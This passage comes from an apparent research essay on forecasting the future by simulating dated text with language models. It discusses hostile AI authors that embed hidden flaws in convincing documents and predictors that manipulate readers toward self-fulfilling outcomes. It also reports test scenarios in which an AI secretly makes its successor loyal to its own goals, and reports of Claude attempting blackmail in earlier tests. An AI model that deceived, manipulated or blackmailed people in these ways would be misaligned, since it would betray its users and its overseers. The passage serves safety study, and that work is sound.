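Another approach is to mix real and generated pages and see whether a judge can tell them apart. Earlier experiments did this for style or plausibility, with chats, court arguments, research abstracts and historical prose. To test foresight, researchers would use a point-in-time model and a date that has since passed. The judge must not know what happened, or a single wrong election result would give the page away. If half the pages are real, the best possible judge is right with probability

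1/2 + D/2

where D, the total variation distance, measures how far the model's distribution of pages is from the true one. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the example of the prime minister, D is 0.552, so a judge who knows the constitution could be right about 78 percent of the time by rejecting every impossible page. If a model's pages had exactly the right probabilities, even this judge could only guess.

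The remaining approach is to wait for the outcome and score the combination of events. Suppose the government loses the vote and the country gets a new prime minister. The model that accounts for the links between events gave this combination 20 percent, and the model that draws each event separately gave it 3.2 percent. Averaged over the three possible outcomes, the first model would lead by about 90 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, several times the largest gap between professionals and bots. If each event were scored separately, the two models would get identical scores.

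Scoring combinations gets difficult as pages get longer. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, so most of them would appear once or not at all in a thousand sampled pages. History also happens only once, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 20 percent was the right probability. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this second problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the development of civilizations, because researchers can replay a game many times from the same starting point and observe the range of outcomes. They can also change one thing and see what difference it makes. A game is far simpler than the world, but researchers can use it to test whether models that forecast single events well also forecast combinations well.

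### Futures that seemed implausible

A judge who doesn't know what happened has to rely on what seems plausible, and recent forecasts about AI show how unreliable that can be. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

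Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. Alexander counts the forecast among those that underestimated AI progress. One such miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, because events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Misses that are nearly all in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent,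 because if AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of revenue, test scores and mathematical discoveries will all be too low.

The same dependence affects a simulated page. A model that underestimates AI progress will get the business news, the science news and probably the employment figures wrong in the same direction, and the page will still be coherent. When Todd made his forecast, a reader comparing two pages for September 2026, one reporting a FrontierMath score of 32 percent and the other 94 percent, would probably have found the first more realistic. Training a model on such readers' preferences would have taught it to write the page with the wrong score.

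## When AI systems write much of the future's text

AI systems already write a measurable share of the web. If they write much of what people publish in December 2036, a model that accurately predicts that text has to imitate AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this changes what a model should produce when given a future date, and that the result could be dangerous.

### How much AI systems already write

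*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* used a program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text, and ran it on two large collections of training text that extend past 2022. The estimated probability was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions that language models overuse, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Both collections had already gone through quality filtering, so ordinary filtering does not keep AI text out of training sets.

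Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough estimate for the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In the latest snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

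| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5% |

The share of pages containing AI text can't keep growing by 8.1 points a year while older human pages stay online, so growth will have to slow at some point. At that rate, the share would reach half by late 2029 and 100% by about the start of 2036. The trend suggests a much higher share in December 2036 but isn't enough to estimate how high.

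Detectors make mistakes in both directions. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues used snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. Their main detector flagged 4.5 percent of the old pages that were only in English, and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector flagged just 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating the main detector's flags as errors. On one set of English texts that AI had written in full, the main detector caught about 72 percent. It caught only 36 percent of AI text in other languages. A simplified version of the correction for these errors is

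true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 30 percent of English pages, the true share is (0.30 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 38 percent. The researchers' own statistical model estimates error rates for different types of page and allows for uncertainty in them.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector on a sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing in only 10 percent. They did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, but a detection rate of 72 percent would raise the figure only to about 13 percent, far below 32.8 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies used different thresholds for flagging a page and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text. The share for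 English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three.

For date labels, the share of AI writing among new pages matters more than the share in a whole snapshot, because every snapshot also contains many pages from before ChatGPT. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues got the same result for newly published websites, but cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code and that these are not a random selection. If the figure is roughly right, a model trained with date labels could learn that AI often wrote text labelled 2026 but almost never wrote text labelled 2019.

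The share of AI-written text also varies between sites. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in about 9 percent, mostly in small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates of over 5 percent for new English Wikipedia articles, about 2.5 percent for Reddit posts, and roughly 40 percent for articles on Medium and Quora. This variation is another reason to label training text with its web address as well as its date.

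Some estimates of AI-written text are too close to the detector's error rate to be informative. Ozdemir (2026) estimates in *From Perceptions to Evidence* that AI rewrote or revised about 2.5 percent of articles from three Turkish news outlets between 2023 and 2026. The classifier misclassified about 3 percent of its test articles, so it could have produced a similar figure for outlets that never used AI.

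Ozdemir also describes a mistake that shows how AI text can make even a correct date label less reliable. In January 2026, a Turkish newspaper printed a line-up for Fenerbahçe's match against Aston Villa that included players who had already left the club. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up, it gave almost the same names. If the newspaper did use a chatbot, its article was correctly dated 2026 but described an earlier year's team. A model trained on many such articles would learn that the facts in a text can be years older than its date label.

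AI writing also changes in ways that are hard to extrapolate. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical AI words, such as "delve" and "pivotal", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These words became twice as common between early 2023 and early 2024, then hardly changed. Em dashes stayed at around 5 per 10,000 words through 2024 but reached 11 in 2026. A model that extended the trends of 2023 would have predicted far too many uses of "delve" and missed the rise in dashes. Extending the trends of 2026 by ten years would probably go wrong in the same way, because the systems that will write in 2036 don't exist yet.

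### What a later date implies about the author

Hubinger and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI". It wrote a short essay that ended with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author right after the title, with no essay in between, it answered "Sophia". The model may have recognized its own essay as typical AI writing. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that articles ending with a line about their author may mostly be AI-written, and that post-training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

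They expect models to attribute more text to AI authors over time, because any given document is more likely to come from an AI system as these systems publish more. As AI systems improve, they also become the most likely source of exceptional work. For example, an extremely strong game of chess in 1990 almost certainly came from human players, while by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

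Suppose that AI systems produce work of some exceptional quality once in 100 documents, and humans once in 10,000. These numbers are invented. If AI systems write a share s of all documents, the probability that an exceptional one comes from an AI is

P(AI | exceptional) = 0.01s / (0.01s + 0.0001(1 − s))

The result is about 9 percent when AI systems write 0.1 percent of documents, and about 98 percent when they write 30 percent. The table also includes a case where AI systems are only ten times as likely as humans to produce such work.

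| AI share of documents | Ordinary document | Exceptional, AI ten times as likely | Exceptional, AI 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% | 98% |

A later date therefore moves the model down the table, and a request for better work moves it to the right. The newspaper header from 2036 only moves it down, because a front page is ordinary work that humans produce every day. A prompt for a brilliant research paper from 2036 moves it both down and to the right.

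A realistic prediction of future text can include AI authors. But a model with a cutoff in June 2026 has been trained only on AI writing from before then, so it will probably make the AI reporters of 2036 write like AI systems from 2026.

### From an AI author to a manipulative one

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the AI author might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their example is again a complete solution to the alignment problem, this time dated a year ahead. Human researchers are unlikely to find one so soon, but a hostile and very capable AI could easily publish a convincing document with a hidden flaw. People who followed it would then build systems that served the AI's purposes. If the model assigns a higher probability to a hostile AI author than to human researchers, its best prediction is the flawed document.

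This can happen even if the language model has no hostile goals. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human expert who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Following that expert's advice would be unwise, even though the expert means no harm. It can also happen if the training text contains no writing by hostile AI systems. A model that assigns some probability to such systems should assign them a higher probability after a prompt presents work that humans were unlikely to produce.

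The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The model infers who wrote a document, and doesn't merely continue its style.
- It gives hostile AI systems enough probability to compete with human authors and with well-behaved AI systems.
- Hostile systems would publish text designed to mislead people who consult predictions. Hubinger and colleagues concede that many would not care to.
- The model can write a convincing imitation, and readers act on it without finding the flaw.

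The second assumption is often the hardest to judge. Knowing that a text's author is 98 percent likely to be an AI doesn't help us determine whether that AI is hostile, because a well-behaved AI could produce equally good work. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method would be safe mainly in the futures where people needed it least, because predicting future AI systems' work is fairly safe if they are likely to be well behaved but dangerous if they are likely to be hostile.

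Taking more samples can also raise the risk. Suppose each exceptional document has a 98 percent chance of having an AI author, and one AI author in 100 is manipulative. Each of these documents then has about a 1 percent chance of imitating a manipulative AI. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about 63 percent. But if the model is already certain whether the AI systems of that year are hostile, either all the AI-written samples imitate hostile systems or none do, so taking more samples adds little risk.

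Forecasting from a thousand sampled pages is safer than this suggests, because a program can count the outcomes without anybody reading the pages or following their advice. A hostile author could distort the count only by writing a large share of the pages. Using a single research paper as instructions is much riskier.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a later date makes a model more likely to imitate an AI author, or whether it ever leads the model to imitate a hostile one. Developers could test the effect on authorship fairly easily. They could train a model on text labeled with both the date and the type of author, have it write pages dated 2019, 2026 and 2036, and then measure the probability it assigns to an AI author at the end of each page. An ordinary AI-text detector would be less informative, because a language model wrote all the pages, whichever author it was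 imitating.

### Remedies and their objections

Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models predict only the next few months, which leaves less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI. However, humans are even less likely to solve alignment completely by next month than within ten years, so a short horizon can make a hostile author more probable when the request is ambitious. Users also can't get around the limit by presenting each month's predicted research as already finished and asking for the next month's, because a year of research that appears overnight is harder to explain as human work than research that took a year. The remedy is also less promising now than in 2023, because AI systems contribute to about a third of newly dated pages. Even tomorrow's text will have many AI authors, although few people would call today's systems superintelligent.

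Developers could instead use a point-in-time model to predict only up to the present. For instance, a model trained only on text up to 2015 would assign a much lower probability to a powerful AI having written a document dated 2020. This approach limits the amount of training text, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling large human-written datasets now for future developers to use. It also depends on reliable dates, since a few misdated pages can reveal later events, as happened with the historical models.

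A variant trains the model on all available text but prompts it with an altered past, such as a 2020 in which a nuclear war halted AI research. The training text contradicts this premise, so the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence of deception. Neither version can produce the newspaper of December 2036, and both are useful mainly for research that could have happened earlier.

**Worlds with less AI.** A prompt can include news of events that would make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster at computer chip factories or a long slump in AI investment. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. But a prompt can contain only reports of these events, and a powerful AI could fake them.

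Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reported disaster really happens. If the AI would certainly fake these reports, they are about ten times as likely to be fake as true, and the probability of a hidden AI rises to 91 percent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of certainty, and falls to about 9 percent if only one hidden AI in 100 would fake this particular disaster. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a hostile AI could learn which reports people use in their prompts and arrange for them to appear, which seems less plausible for an unusual prompt that nobody has published.

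This remedy is unsuitable for realistic forecasting in any case, because a front page from a 2036 without chip factories would have different prices, jobs and elections from the real one.

Removing all AI writing from the training text might teach the model that its data contains only human writing, even in a world full of AI. Hubinger and colleagues object that a small amount of missed AI text would contradict this rule, and that nobody knows how to make a model learn it. A hostile AI could also persuade humans to write what it wanted.

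Detector errors would make AI text hard to filter out. About 32.8 percent of English pages contain AI text. A filter that caught 72 percent of them and wrongly removed 4.5 percent of the others would still leave AI text in about one in eight of the remaining pages. In the invented example where AI is 100 times as likely to produce exceptional work, the filter would lower the probability that an exceptional work had an AI author only from 98 to 93 percent. To bring that probability below 50 percent, the filter would have to catch about 98 percent of AI pages. Even that may not be enough, because exceptional AI writing is probably harder to detect than average AI writing.

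Keeping only pages that a crawler saved before 2022 would be a simpler and more reliable filter, but the training data would contain nothing about the years since.

**Labelling AI text.** Developers could keep AI text in the training data and label each page by type of author. A user could then request a page from 2036 with a human author. This would keep recent news in the data and let a model learn that AI authors exist without imitating them by default. But if a detector assigns the labels, some will be wrong. If one in eight pages labelled "human" contains AI text, the probability of an AI author is the same 93 percent when a user requests exceptional human work.

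Better evidence about authorship is often hard to get. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question is still unsettled. Labels would be more reliable if AI companies or publishers attached them when the text was written.

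Users can limit requests to work that humans could plausibly produce. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a series of increasingly ambitious prompts, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can deliver raises the probability of an AI author without improving the answer. They consider this a real restriction because it rules out work that no human group could do. The restriction hardly matters for a simulated newspaper, which contains only ordinary reporting. But limiting requests doesn't lower the share of ordinary articles that AI systems will write in 2036.

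### How writing about AI affects models

To predict what an AI will write or do, a model has to rely on the text about AI in its training data. Much of that text is science fiction about rebellious machines and research on how AI systems could go wrong. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such text makes the models trained on it behave worse, because they learn to predict bad behaviour from an AI and then act as they predict an AI would.

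Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model's training data was ordinary web text, and another's was web text without most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

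The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in one set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the other set. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

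| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected the models' choices, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The improvement also carried over to questions without related documents, but the harm from bad examples did not. Even after all the models had the same post-training and were given a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

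After post-training, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model, which doesn't fit the simple version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The experiment is also limited because the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task, and because they were far smaller than commercial models.

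Later work has given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the experiment. According to Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the OpenAI researchers found that the effects tended to disappear when they trained the models to reason, and saw no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Anthropic reports more success from training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI systems, which improved behaviour in situations very different from those in the text. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's belief that "internet text that portrays AI as evil" was the source of Claude's attempts at blackmail in earlier tests. This explanation is plausible, but the company's belief is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison like that of Tice and colleagues.

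Baines and colleagues examined how easily later training can override such documents. They used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that followed a fair set of rules called the Charter. They then fine-tuned them on 8,192 example decisions in which the Charter and the cheapest choice always agreed. In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time.

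When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour the cheapest choice over the Charter, that figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before. A model's statements about an AI's values can therefore differ greatly from its behaviour when it acts as that AI.

The base-model results are the most relevant to simulating the future, because a model can simulate a newspaper without being trained as an assistant. They suggest that the AI systems in a simulated 2036 will behave partly as people up to 2026 imagined they would, which is another example of the counterfactual present. If most stories about AI are about rebellion, a model may simulate too many AI rebellions, even if it forecasts elections and prices well. None of these experiments varied the date, so they don't show whether a label such as "2036"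 would strengthen the effect.

### Training on generated text

AI text can also make models worse even when it isn't about AI. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, in which each new model trains on the output of earlier ones and quality declines with each generation. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if the training text is entirely artificial.

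Rare events can disappear when models are trained on other models' text. Suppose that 1 percent of real front pages report a major earthquake, and a model has learned this correctly. If it writes 100 pages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them reports a major earthquake. A new model trained only on those pages would not learn that such earthquakes happen, so its own pages would leave them out, and later models couldn't recover them. This loss would particularly harm simulations of the future, because ten years of history will contain many individually unlikely events.

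Keeping the real pages in the training set prevents this, because every new model is still trained on examples of earthquakes. The same review reports that adding real text to each generation's training data, instead of replacing the real text, can reduce collapse, but only if the proportion of real text stays high enough.

Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of artificial text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. AI text passed that share of the web years ago, yet newer models have continued to improve, so some AI text on the web doesn't immediately cause collapse. This doesn't refute the proof, which concerns simplified models, and developers have also improved their training methods and filters.

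Another approach is to check generated text before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model than a language model. Checking can improve the next model, but the benefit depends on how selective and how biased the checker is. A page dated 2036 can't yet be checked against real events, so the checker would have to judge whether it is plausible. Each round of training would then remove more of the futures that seem implausible now.

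## Predictions that influence the future they describe

Suppose a model writes a front page for December 2036 that reports a bank failure, and the bank's customers read it in 2026. They might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Or regulators might read the page and rescue the bank, which would make the prediction wrong. To forecast such events accurately, a model has to account for the effect of its own output, but training on past text gives it no practice at this.

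### Why past text doesn't settle the question

A model with a cutoff in June 2026 has never influenced its own training text, because people wrote that text before the model existed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training therefore doesn't reward a model for accounting for its influence. Training doesn't reward ignoring that influence either, since the text has no examples where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. A model that accounts for its influence and one that ignores it could have the same loss.

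In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores all connections between its prediction and the world it is predicting, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. Training text shows how other forecasters affect events. For example, it includes people's reasoning about how their own forecasts will be received. A model could learn that published forecasts change what people do, and apply this to its own output.

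### Two accurate forecasts of the same shortage

A fixed point is a prediction that is accurate once people have reacted to it. If f(p) is the real probability of an event after someone announces the probability p, then p is a fixed point when

f(p) = p

In an invented example, a newspaper prints a model's estimate of the risk that a city will run out of petrol next month. If the announced risk is below 50 percent, drivers carry on as usual and the real risk is 20 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, they rush to fill their tanks and the real risk is 95 percent. When the announced risk is p and the resulting real risk is f(p), the expected log loss is −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p), and lower is better.

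| Announced risk | Real risk | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

Both 20 and 95 percent are fixed points. A system that chooses the announcement with the lowest expected loss will pick 95 percent and probably cause a shortage. It picks 95 percent because an almost certain outcome is easier to predict than an uncertain one, so it needs no preference for shortages. Hubinger and colleagues note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones, and they worry that a powerful predictor could make the world more predictable through its predictions.

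A model that only adjusts its announcement to match the real risk doesn't favor either fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that the fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and on how it updates. In the petrol example, a first guess of 30 percent leads to 20 percent, and a first guess of 60 percent leads to 95 percent. This model is safer because it doesn't select outcomes, but it can still arrive at the worse one.

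People might refuse to act on a forecast if doing so would lead to a bad outcome, which would rule out some harmful fixed points. But each driver who expects a fuel shortage is better off with a full tank, even though everyone would be better off if nobody rushed to buy fuel. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about investors who sell because a model predicts a falling market.

The form of the prediction also matters. Suppose the drivers react as before, but they see one simulated page instead of a probability. A page that reports a shortage raises the real risk to 95 percent, and any other page leaves it at 20 percent. If the model writes shortage pages a fraction x of the time, the overall risk is 0.95x + 0.20(1 − x). The model is now calibrated only if this risk equals x, which happens when 80 percent of pages report a shortage.

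### Retraining on the reactions

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of models that change the data they predict. In one of their examples, a bank expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best model for the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

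Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast, one that matches the real probability after it is announced, may not have the lowest average error. In one version, announcing a probability p of heads makes the real probability 0.6 + 0.2p, so the stable forecast is 75 percent. The forecast that minimizes average squared error is about 83 percent, which makes the real probability about 77 percent. This forecast is off by more than six points, but it lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because the coin has become more predictable.

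Repeated retraining leads to the stable announcement. If the first model announces 50 percent, the coin comes up heads 70 percent of the time. A model retrained on those results announces 70 percent, which raises the real figure to 74 percent, and the next two rounds raise it to 74.8 and then almost 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, drivers who see a forecast of heavy traffic may go elsewhere and leave the road clear. A retrained model may then forecast a clear road, which can bring the drivers back, and the forecasts can keep alternating.

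The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem made published economic forecasts invalid. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), three scholars replied that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as outcomes respond continuously to predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find such calibrated predictions efficiently, but that these predictions are not always desirable. The predicted 95 percent risk of a petrol shortage is an example.

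### When influence improves the score

A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score. The log loss used to train language models is proper only if predictions don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when predictions affect outcomes smoothly, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point, meaning a prediction that matches the outcome probabilities it produces. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

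For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that keep the error as small as they like, but these rules penalize mistakes very unevenly. If announcing a higher probability can raise the real one by up to the same amount, their rule for keeping errors to about one percentage point penalizes a mistake near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes, and a newspaper page has far more than three.

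These results describe a system that picks its reports to maximize its score, and a language model may not do this. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen without anyone intending it:

- The model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Competition might favour models whose forecasts come true, including those that influence events.
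- A model trained only on history might start using its influence once it knows that people read its output.
- Developers might create powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of the network's weights.

The training method also matters. Treutlein and Hudson explain that ordinary next-token training compares a prediction with an outcome that it treats as given. Training would therefore lead towards fixed points even if the prediction did affect the outcome. Reinforcement learning that rewards high-scoring answers would also reward answers that scored well by changing the outcome. The forecasting experiments of Turtel, Chandak and their colleagues avoided this problem because the events were already over. A company would face the problem if it used the same kind of reward on published forecasts of future events.

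*Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that training may favour honesty, because reporting an honest probability is simpler than estimating it and then working out which report would score best. A commenter argued that oracles would naturally be myopic, meaning that they would optimise each answer only for its own accuracy. One of the two researchers agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training pushes towards it and it can't be guaranteed. Myopia also wouldn't prevent the petrol shortage, because announcing 95 percent makes that same answer more accurate.

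### Separate forecasts for each decision

A prediction affects events mainly through what people do in response, so users can ask what would happen after each possible decision. For example, they can request one set of front pages in which the government rations petrol and another in which it doesn't.

However, a forecaster can then influence which decision people make. Hudson describes an example in which one action has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the user picks the better action and the expected log loss is 0.69. If it falsely reports 20 percent for the better action and still reports 25 percent for the other, the user picks the worse action. The expected loss falls to 0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

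Hudson's solution is to give each of two forecasters its own score minus the other's. For each action, the user believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster lies and the other is honest, the user still chooses the better action. The liar's expected loss on that action is 0.92 and the honest forecaster's is 0.69, so lying leaves the liar 0.23 worse off. Steering the user towards a more predictable action would help both forecasters equally, so neither would gain an advantage.

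The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In that world, this kind of scoring prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. Forecasts can be scored only after the outcome is known, so the method is more practical for short horizons.

### Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

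*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes another solution, the counterfactual oracle. The system hides a few randomly chosen answers from everyone and later scores them automatically against what happened. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

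In one experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The fixed point for this company, meaning the prediction that would come true if people read it, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The oracle avoids selecting a fixed point by predicting what a company would earn if nobody read the prediction, whereas most readers want to know what the company will actually earn.

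Sometimes it is more useful to ask what would happen if nobody published a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. If the risk of a petrol shortage is 20 percent when nobody publishes a forecast, a counterfactual oracle will also announce 20 percent and cause no panic.

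The method fails when there are other predictors. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to take a question whose answer was hidden to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if its own answer will stay hidden but people will read the other's.

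In the company example, suppose investors react to whichever forecast they see. If one oracle would predict 6, the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, and the predictions keep rising until both reach 10.5. This is the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid, and the oracles reach it even though neither is trying to influence anyone.

A commenter suggested having oracles assume that nobody can read any oracle's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues consider a milder version, in which people commit in advance to ignore the model's output if a random number generator gives a certain result. They are pessimistic because other AI systems may still predict the output and act on it. They conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI at all, or, with some caveats, only the past. Neither kind of prediction would give a realistic page for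 2036, when people will surely consult many predictors.

Training a counterfactual oracle is also slow. If developers hide one answer in 100, then 10,000 questions give only 100 training examples, and they must wait ten years to score each ten-year prediction.

### Keeping consequences out of training

A more recent proposal restricts training instead of what the model predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's initial assumptions. The effects of published predictions must never become a reward or influence which later models the developers select. Most training text would take the form "someone claimed this", with its source and date, so that the model treats a claim as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate.

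Such a model can still predict the effects of its own answers. It could estimate a 95 percent risk of a petrol shortage if the newspaper prints an alarming forecast and 20 percent if it prints nothing. Each estimate assumes a given choice by the newspaper, so the model doesn't have to find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate once it is published. A separate safety check would then compare the two estimates and withhold the alarming forecast.

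Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. They have not yet specified an algorithm for converting ordinary text into the required form. The effects of predictions could also be hard to keep out of the data for long. If newspapers print the model's forecasts and a crawler collects the articles, the next model will train on people's reactions to those forecasts.

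### Adding a model's output to its own training text

The online discussion participant who proposed measuring the probability of the 2040 headline "France enters war!" also suggested a way to estimate a document's influence. A model writes a textbook on fusion power under a future date. A researcher then changes the book's date to the current year, trains the model slightly on the book, and measures the headline's probability again. The participant thought the change in probability would show whether the model predicted that releasing the book would make war more or less likely.

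A small calculation shows what the test would measure. Let d be the textbook, h the headline, and η the size of the training step. For a small step, the change in the headline's log-probability is approximately

η × ∇ log P(h) · ∇ log P(d)

Each ∇ term is the direction in which adjusting the model's weights makes that text more probable. The result is large if adjustments that make the textbook more probable also make the headline more probable, whatever the reason. For example, the ITER fusion reactor is in southern France, so a fusion textbook may mention France often. Training on it could make "France" more probable in every headline, including those about football. The size of the change also depends on η, and the researcher can't determine which value to use from the publication of a book.

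Even if the model responded only to the book's meaning, the change in its predictions would not estimate the book's causal effect. A detailed textbook on fusion plants labelled 2026 would be evidence that fusion research was already more advanced than the model had predicted. The model might then predict cheaper energy and fewer wars, but these would result from the research, which exists whether or not anyone publishes the book. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a prediction as an intervention, meaning a change made from outside that leaves earlier causes as they were. Measuring the effect of releasing a prediction requires comparing the outcome with what would happen if it were not released. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the theory of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't define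 this comparison, because it leaves out the case where nobody uses a predictive model.

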